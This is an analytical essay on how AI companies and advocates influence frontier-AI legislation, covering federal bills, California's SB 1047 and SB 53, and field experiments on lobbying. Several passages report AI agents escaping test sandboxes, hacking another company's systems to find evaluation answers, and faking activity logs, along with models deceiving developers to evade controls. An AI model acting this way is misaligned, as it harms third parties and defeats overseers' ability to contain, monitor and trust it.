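The order in the table matches the prediction, but the labs' help may not be the reason. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had already included licensing in 2023. Disclosure rules were easy to draft because states had already written some, and legislators in many fields try mild rules before harsh ones. The summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of their test environments, probably did more than anything else to make stronger bills possible. It is too early to compare the December proposals with detailed responses from the labs.

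Some ideas that could hurt the labs came from their own employees. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Slower progress could do a lab serious harm, but an international limit would also bind its competitors. Congress's direct response was the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which asked much less of the companies. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says the act responds to the statement by having the government track how far AI systems can develop their successors. A few months later, the SAFE AI draft went further by including possible limits on growth.

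The bills offer little evidence that labs are using safety rules to burden small rivals. The July version of FRONTIER would require companies to pay for ongoing outside assessments only if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Annual audits would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report before releasing it, but few small companies could afford that much computation. A fast-growing competitor might still find the rules harder to follow than an established lab would.

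### Risks with and without a sponsor

Some bills deal with problems that labs would like Congress to solve. In July 2026, Schiff and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to help AI companies share information about distillation attacks, in which a foreign developer copies a model by training another one on its answers. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) describes such attacks as a national security risk, and they also threaten the labs' business. The bill fits the prediction about well-funded specialists, though it isn't clear how much work any lab did on it.

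The GUARD Act is a counterexample, at least to the idea that Congress takes up only the risks that labs want it to. It would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages, which would cost them money and probably drive away some customers. Yet the bill had versions in both the House and the Senate, and no lab is known to have sponsored it. The Future of Privacy Forum counted four other major chatbot bills in Congress. Schiff and Sen. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced another in June. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from Curtis's office, cites growing concern about children relying on chatbots for emotional support.

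These bills are also evidence against the claim that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to present harms. Schiff worked on chatbots, distillation and the licensing of frontier models within about six months. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers on the same day that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Even the Great American AI Act draft would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Congress could do more about several risks at once because attention to AI as a whole was growing.

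Bills about catastrophic risk could still accidentally weaken protection against present harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that drafting problems in FRONTIER might lead courts to strike down state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI. The bill's sponsors meant to override only state rules on catastrophic risk.

None of this refutes Hall and Deardorff, because their specialist does not have to be a company. Child-safety groups can help a member write a chatbot bill, and parents give the member a reason to want one. The media companies at the journalism hearing had money and a strong interest in how labs use their articles. The prediction would fail if a risk that no organized group works on got as much effort from lawmakers as an equally serious risk that many groups work on. Discrimination and police surveillance, which are both missing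 from the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the June draft, are an imperfect comparison. Civil rights groups work on both, and Congress may have left them out because other committees or laws cover them. A proper test would need some agreement on how serious each risk is and a record of how many hours of help each office received, and neither exists.

### Who supplies evidence

Groups outside the industry can supply plenty of evidence, as Tran and colleagues found in a study of comments to federal agencies. The study covered 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) from ten agencies. After removing comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates and some other material, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labeled by hand.

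In documents of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.4 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Individuals cited about 40 percent fewer than businesses. Businesses relied mainly on websites, while civil society groups cited more of every type of source, including research articles, laws and government documents.

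Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, made 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 49 percent for civil society groups.

These comments went to agencies, not legislators, and Tran and colleagues do not know what effect they had. Their sample of businesses also includes many that are not frontier labs. Still, the results suggest that labs' advantage does not come from providing more published evidence than others do. A subsidy has to reduce an aide's workload, and a comment with 60 footnotes may add to it. A lab can phone the aide, explain what its own model did last week and offer two paragraphs of bill text, but citation counts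 do not measure that kind of help.

Which evidence legislators use also depends on their allies. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Furnas and colleagues of the research that congressional committees and think tanks cited. Only 5 percent of the papers had citations from both the Democratic and the Republican side. Even a civil society group with excellent evidence may therefore reach mainly the legislators who already agree with it, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

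Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of FRONTIER's sponsors, said that researchers, experts and civil society advocates had helped improve the bill after the June draft. He did not mention companies, but they may have helped too, since politicians have obvious reasons to credit advocates rather than lobbyists in public.

### Different companies, different risks

Companies lobby on different subjects. Nvidia lobbies on export controls, for example, and OpenAI on copyright. At the Senate hearings, Nvidia's Dally said that AI software could travel anywhere in the world "at the press of a button", which suggests there is little point in trying to contain it. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules would put less of the burden on companies that develop general-purpose models.

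Lobbying reports don't directly test the prediction about which risks the subsidy favors, because Anthropic and Nvidia can both report lobbying on export controls while asking for opposite things. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for federal law are more alike than their commercial differences would suggest, since both rely on disclosure and outside evaluation of severe risks. The evidence therefore supports the predicted differences between a chip company and a frontier lab, but only weakly supports them between two labs that sell similar products.

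### What labs choose to disclose

Lawmakers reacted quickly after learning of incidents inside labs. Houchin said in her July statement that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". In November, Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer, who was working with her on the SAFE AI Act, also cited recent incidents as a reason to act quickly.

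This is what we would expect if lawmakers depend on labs to disclose such risks. It also suggests that disclosure can work against a lab's interests, because the companies' reports gave lawmakers reasons to write the kind of bill that would burden the companies most. A lab that foresaw this might have kept quiet, unless it expected the incident to become public anyway.

Information can also reach lawmakers without a lab's consent. Former insiders, including William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, testified at the last of the six Senate hearings. The Great American AI Act draft would have protected employees who report violations of federal AI laws.

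The prediction about disclosure is hard to test because nobody outside the labs can count undisclosed incidents. Mandatory reporting would help. Some state laws already require it, so some disclosures in 2026 may not have been voluntary. How much reporting laws help depends on which incidents they cover. The June draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. FRONTIER added them in July, but only when the deception happens outside a designed test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A lab's own staff would usually be the first to decide whether an incident met that standard.

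## Company advice in California's frontier AI bills

Researchers can trace some company advice from a July 2024 letter to a California law that took effect in January 2026. Companies wrote to lawmakers about two bills by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and committee staff recorded how the bills changed. Researchers can't trace a lab's advice into federal statute because Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

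### What SB 1047 first required

Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The following month, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that developers would have to determine that a model was safe before training it. A later version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) in June, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about ten times the computation used for any model of the time, and cost more than $100 million to train.

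Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If that risk remained after training, the developer could not release the model. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would collect yearly compliance certificates, accredit outside auditors and receive reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor.

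The committee's staff did some technical analysis of their own on how much fine-tuning, or extra training, could make a safe model dangerous. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). They had no official figure for GPT-4's training data, so they used leaked specifications suggesting 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. They warned that the leak might not be reliable.

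### What the companies told legislators

Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter on July 23 that detailed changes to the bill and promised support if legislators made all of them. The company agreed that catastrophic risks were serious and that the private sector had too little incentive to manage them. But it did not want the state to set standards for safety protocols and sue over them before anyone came to harm. It proposed instead that each developer write and publish its own protocol, and share liability if a flaw in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

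Some of Anthropic's arguments drew on experience that legislators could not check. The company said its leaders had spent months refining its safety policy, yet found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It also said a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract the people responding to an incident.

Google and Meta opposed the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that developers would be less willing to release models openly if they might be held responsible for everything other people did with them.

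OpenAI (2024) thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussion, but argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that his bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, as OpenAI suggested no new wording, though it did object to state agencies overseeing biological and nuclear risks.

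### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill. It draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring nonprofits, and on a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21.

| Anthropic's request | Amended bill |
|---|---|
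| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can seek a court order earlier |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency takes over three of its duties |
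| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and exclude contractors | Lighter duties for contractors, but protections still broad |

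Anthropic called the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this.

*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". This is better evidence of influence than the table because it comes from the person who made the changes, but it also means that Anthropic was not alone in asking for them. More than 130 startup founders had signed a letter claiming that the bill could send developers to jail, a fear based on its perjury clause. In June, Wiener had promised the Assembly committee that he would keep working on enforcement, and in July he had told a startup audience that he was open to dropping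 the Frontier Model Division.

Some amendments went against Anthropic's wishes. For instance, the state would now write binding rules for auditors, which the company listed among its remaining concerns. A trade coalition was even less satisfied. In a letter published by CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, the coalition acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training but complained that most of its core concerns remained.

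Lab employees also influenced the bill, leading to stronger whistleblower protections that their employers had not requested. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google wrote in a public letter that whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many AI risks come from legal activity. The Assembly committee quoted the letter at the top of its analysis and recommended stronger protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add them because insiders felt muzzled by nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic then asked legislators to narrow those protections, mostly without success.

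### The veto and the governor's experts

The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 to 9, according to Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom, who had been under pressure from his own party, vetoed it in late September 2024. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the August amendments had improved the bill but it still had "substantial problems".

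Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly matched the companies' arguments. He rejected the view, central to OpenAI's letter, that California had no role in matters of national security. His main complaint, which industry groups had also made, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later also focused on the largest models and exempted smaller companies from most of its duties, so this complaint does not fully explain the veto.

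He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, had supported SB 1047, so the disagreement was not simply between industry and academia.

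The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, summing up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that labs disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outside experts evaluate them, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The group thought labs had the fullest information about their models' risks, and compared this with the tobacco industry's private knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It therefore relied on companies for evidence but did not want to let them choose what to reveal.

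Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on how to carry out the resulting law. Dean Ball, a member of that report's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI, and one of its writers has moved to the California agency that receives incident reports. These moves came after their work on the report and are not evidence of bias in it.

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

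In July 2025, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to draw on the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 along with the Secure AI Project. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill much narrower than SB 1047.

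The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

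Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalize what it and many competitors, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. The law accepts a system card, the document that labs usually publish with a new model, as the required transparency report. The main additions to existing practice were incident reporting, whistleblower protections and fines for labs that break their own promises.

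A lab can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This may matter more than it seemed to in 2025. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels.

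The committee listed only one frontier lab, Anthropic, as a supporter, alongside unions, AI safety groups and children's advocates. The listed opponents were mostly trade associations. OpenAI was on neither list, though it again argued for consistent federal rules in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*.

Days before the final vote on SB 53, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone was harmed. The committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise attributed the weaker provisions to industry lobbying.

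The whistleblower protections shrank as well. They no longer covered contractors, such as outside auditors and people whom labs hire to attack their models in tests. Among employees, they covered only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer without those duties who noticed something alarming might have no protection under the new law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints about these late changes.

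SB 53 gave developers 15 days to report incidents and excluded contractors from its whistleblower protections, both of which Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully in 2024. It also let companies decide what their frameworks contained, as Anthropic had originally proposed, but omitted the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter, the company had warned that transparency alone might leave labs facing "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 added fines, but $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

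Newsom signed the law in September 2025 and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, described it as a blueprint for other states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that he said elsewhere that the bill "does a little, not enough", and objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Without the audits, the law followed the working group's principle of "trust" much more than its principle of "verify".

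### The law's first year

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, looking for the answers to the evaluation. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

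The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Some of OpenAI's agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, but the law counts deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, which seems plausible, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the hack raised that risk.

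Lawmakers know little about how well companies follow the rest of the law. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack. OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53.

California has begun to reconsider some of the provisions it cut. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires labs to undergo an audit. In September 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting, versions of which had all been in SB 1047.

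### Three explanations

Anthropic's help partly fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy to allies. Wiener and Anthropic both wanted a law on catastrophic risk, and the company gave him pages of specific changes for free. Its endorsement of SB 53 also gave him a frontier lab's assurance that the requirements were workable, which helped him answer claims that they would ruin the industry. But a subsidy should help an ally achieve more, and most of Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 would have scaled the bill back. The company also made its support conditional, which looks more like bargaining.

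The nonprofits fit the information-subsidy account better. Calvin's summary of the amendments, for example, explained complicated changes in terms that legislative aides could use. The sponsors continued to support the cause after the veto, when Wiener needed help with a new bill. It is unclear how much of either bill they wrote.

There is stronger evidence that opponents extracted concessions through pressure. The committee's staff gave opposition as the reason for the 2025 cuts, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill "that he would sign". This did not require anyone to change their mind about the danger. Wiener said in 2026 that critics who dismissed the risks as science fiction had been wrong. Newsom had written in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. As far as the record shows, companies had more effect on the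 remedies than on either man's view of the risk. (Wiener has since run for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but these donations cannot explain amendments he had made earlier.)

Some of the advice was also good. Rules on uniform pricing had little to do with preventing catastrophes. A developer starting a months-long training run may not know exactly which tests it will need at the end, so it made sense to record the tests before release rather than before training. The case for letting labs write their own protocols was reasonable in 2024, when few had tried to follow one. Anthropic itself said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and about that much time has now passed.

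The narrower definition of an incident in SB 53 looks much worse in hindsight. The committee did not say which opponents wanted the change. Anthropic had asked for more time to report incidents under SB 1047, but it had not asked for a narrower definition. Nobody has shown that a particular lab was responsible for the change.

### What would show influence

When a company's request later appears in a law, the legislators may have copied the company, heard the same idea from someone else, or already planned the change. Text comparisons like those in the copied-bill studies cannot show which of these happened. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) credit the working group with "sound principles" and mention the need to "leverage industry expertise", but they do not attribute any clause to a company.

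An unusual detail is better evidence of a company's influence than a common request. Many people disliked the perjury clause, but few would independently choose $10 million as the threshold for fine-tuning, although someone else could have suggested that figure before Anthropic did. Anthropic also proposed an unusual remedy, "full securing", under which a developer would keep a few heavily protected copies of a dangerous model instead of deleting it. Calvin doesn't mention this remedy in his summary, where he writes that the amended bill just stopped naming deletion and full shutdown as remedies.

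New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The version that went to the governor kept a 72-hour deadline, protected contractors and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, so at least one legislature was willing to accept stricter terms than SB 53's. But the two states differ in too many other ways for this to show that lobbying caused the difference between the bills.

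The most useful evidence would be dated drafts and emails between Wiener's office, the companies and the sponsors. If the $10 million figure was absent from every draft before July 23 and appeared in one soon afterwards with a note citing Anthropic, the case for Anthropic's influence would be strong. Interviews with the aides who wrote the amendments could show whether they found the company's reasoning convincing or just wanted its endorsement.

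## Whether briefings change lawmakers' views: the experiments

People who worry about labs' briefings often assume that the briefings persuade lawmakers. On this view, an aide who hears that a lab tests its models carefully would become less concerned about loss of control. Hall and Deardorff would expect the aide's opinion to stay much the same while the office does more work on whatever the lab helps with. To test which view is right, some political scientists have persuaded lobbyists, a think tank and a legislative staffer to choose at random whom they contact. None of these experiments involved a frontier lab, and only one was about AI.

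### What researchers can observe

In a field experiment, researchers choose at random which legislators will be contacted, then compare their behavior with that of the legislators who weren't. If the two groups are large enough, they should differ in little else, so the contact probably explains any difference in behavior. Random selection avoids the main concern about Hall and Miler's clean air study, which is that lobbyists may have called the allies they already expected to be most active.

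Researchers can count clicks on a link, names on a bill and posts on social media, but they cannot see what a legislator privately believes. A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an intern, was curious. Cosponsoring a bill, which means adding one's name to a colleague's proposal, is a bigger commitment, but members sometimes do it to please voters or the colleague. A member could also become much more worried about AI and leave no trace because there was no bill to cosponsor.

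Random assignment also sends lobbyists to members they would normally skip. Hall and Deardorff expect allies to respond to lobbying and everyone else to ignore it, so the average effect across a chamber could be close to zero even if lobbying works as they describe. An experiment that finds no effect is therefore stronger evidence against general persuasion than against the subsidy model.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

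In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a December webinar on AI. Their paper *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) compares three kinds of email: a story, expert information with a fact sheet, and, for a control group, only background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The stories included the rivalry between the United States and China, and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

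Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers treat stories and expertise as equally effective. Ethical messages also did as well as economic ones, regardless of party, so state legislators were not interested in AI only as a race with China.

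Some of the extra clicks may just mean that a story or fact sheet was more interesting than the think tank's website, which was the only link in the control email. These results are also about attention, so they are more relevant to risk priority than to risk views. An office can read a story closely and disagree with it. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) tested messages to state legislators about public investment in childcare and found that stories could even reduce support.

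Offices in high-capacity legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures most in need of information may therefore be the hardest to reach. ALEC's model bills, by contrast, appealed most to legislators with few resources, but a finished bill saves an office work, whereas a webinar takes an hour of someone's time. Schiff and Schiff also found more engagement in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

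Public discussion can draw lawmakers' attention to AI too. Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million of the public's tweets about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Members tended to talk about AI more after the public did, but only when the public had been discussing its economic side, not its ethics. The study compared timing and was not an experiment, so some outside event could have prompted both groups.

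### A briefing from inside the legislature

An in-person briefing can change what legislators publicly support, at least when it comes from inside the legislature. In *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), a staffer for the veterans caucus in a southern state legislature offered one-on-one briefings to 76 members of the lower house. For each member, Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs for the staffer to cover. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting toward a credit limit on state scholarships. Its handout explained the problem, current law and proposed change, and gave the cost as more than $200,000 a year. The staffer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

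Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills that the staffer had been assigned to explain to them and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference of about five percentage points was statistically significant and large for a single meeting.

Members had few other places to learn about these bills. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier. In the two-year session after that, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 percent to 4.7 percent. Zelizer did not randomize the committee's abolition, but cosponsorship of other bills did not fall in the same way.

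The briefings mostly affected members whose ideology already inclined them to support a bill, and did not win over members unlikely to support it. Zelizer concludes that information reduced members' uncertainty and, as a side effect, polarized them. The members who signed on had probably learned that a bill suited aims they already had, which is a much smaller change of belief than deciding that veterans deserve more help. Zelizer also found that members often follow their colleagues' cues, which strengthened the effect of the briefings. A lobbyist who briefs one respected member may therefore influence several others, as the theory of allies as messengers predicts.

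### The same information from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists could do as well as the staffer. It reports four experiments run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

The first took place in the same southern legislature, a year after Zelizer's original experiment. The lobbyist was a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had interned for a state senator and interviewed legislators on his public access television show. He met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him. The caucus staffer met 25 of another 29 and gave them the same policy information. A third group heard from neither.

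The other experiments took place in a northern state with high legislative salaries and year-round sessions. In two of them, a private college's in-house lobbyist sent legislators a one-page research sheet about student aid or state grants for college buildings. The sheet on building grants explained how the program worked, reported that only half of the previous year's applications had been funded, and claimed that the grants had helped create 10,000 jobs. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed legislators about student aid. The lobbyists asked for tweets of support because legislators cannot cosponsor a single line in a budget.

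The table shows the percentage of cases in which a legislator publicly supported the bill or program. The last column gives the lobbyist's effect in percentage points, adjusted for differences between bills.

| Experiment | Contact | Not briefed | Briefed by lobbyist | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Meeting | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 |
| North, 2016 | Two emails | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 |
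| North, 2017 | Email and letter | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 |
| North, 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had a statistically significant effect. Contacting the same northern legislators in two successive years did not help either.

The adjusted estimate of the staffer's effect is only four points, although the raw difference was much larger. Members supported 26.7 percent of the bills assigned to the staffer's briefings, over ten points more than without a briefing, but by chance two bills that were popular with everyone came up unusually often in those briefings. Suppose that 60 percent of members support one bill and 10 percent support each of the others, whatever anyone tells them. If the popular bill makes up one in 16 of the bills on a list, average support is about 13 percent. If it makes up one in six, average support is about 18 percent, five points higher, even though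 no one has changed their mind. The adjusted estimate avoids this problem by comparing support for each bill among members who heard about it with support for the same bill among members who did not.

Even the four-point estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of two points to a gain of ten. The adjusted gap of about five points between the staffer and the advocate could also be due to chance. Zelizer's first experiment is better evidence that a staffer's briefing works. The estimate for the advocate is somewhat more precise, and it makes an increase as large as the five points in that experiment unlikely.

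Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff have more credibility than outside advocates. This is plausible, since the advocate openly wanted the bills to pass. But the study compared one staffer with one advocate in one legislature, and members may have preferred that particular staffer.

The design also left out some of the contacts that matter most to lobbyists. In the northern state, the researchers excluded party leaders because the college's lobbyist would not leave contact with them to chance. The lobbyists also made contact only after the text of the bills was largely final. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbying may matter more earlier, when legislators set the agenda and draft provisions. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, for instance, mostly asked for changes to the text.

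Some of the effort was also invisible. One northern legislator replied to the lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Hall and Deardorff expect allies to do this kind of work, and a conversation with a committee chair may help a program more than a tweet.

### Meals, phone calls and donations

Lobbyists have had more success when they changed the setting. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. The firm asked to meet one group in their Capitol offices and another at a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post about it on social media.

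Legislators in the restaurant group were more likely to express support than those in either other group. The researchers reported a difference of more than 25 percentage points in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, while Camp and colleagues cite a 12-point effect from the same experiment. The smaller number may be an average that includes legislators who never came to a meeting.

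The lobbyist made the same request in both places, so legislators probably responded to the more relaxed setting, or to time spent with the lobbyist, rather than to what they learned about the policy. The meals had the least effect on legislators whose ideology was far from the interest group's, and worked better on those who had already taken similar positions. This fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbying activates allies. The results also suggest that the AI industry's dinners and trips matter more than their technical content would imply, although a social media post is a smaller favor than a vote on liability.

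Phone calls from lobbyists seem to achieve little. According to Camp and colleagues, Yan (2020) found that a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. An earlier experiment in Michigan, described in LSE's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), found a larger effect from constituent calls. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of an anti-bullying bill and, if they agreed, immediately connected them to their legislator. Legislators the researchers selected to receive at least one call were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

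The callers were ordinary people with no special knowledge of bullying policy. Legislators may have learned that voters cared about the bill, or that someone was watching their vote. A company with enough money could arrange similar calls about AI without explaining anything about its models.

Donations can help people get a meeting. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organization told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told. The experiment measured access, so it cannot show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. A lab with a famous model may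 not need donations to get a meeting, but a small nonprofit that wants to warn lawmakers about that model might find it much harder to get one.

### Experiments that asked about beliefs

Survey experiments can get closer to what officials think, because researchers can ask them. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and some to Democrats. On average, policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences both moved toward the evidence, whether or not it suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis and got nearly identical results. This confirms the calculations, but they did not survey new officials.

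*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured policies as well as beliefs in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Measuring policies is useful because people who have just read an expert finding may repeat it back to the researcher and forget it by the next day. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In a second experiment, telling some mayors about evidence that reminder letters work on taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

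Officials can therefore learn from evidence and act on it. But a mayor can adopt reminder letters without writing a national law, and few people have strong feelings about such letters. The information also came from researchers with nothing to sell. Lee's and Hjort's results are a reason to doubt that lawmakers ignore evidence in general, but Camp and colleagues' results suggest they may discount it when it comes from a lobbyist.

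### What lawmakers say about AI risk

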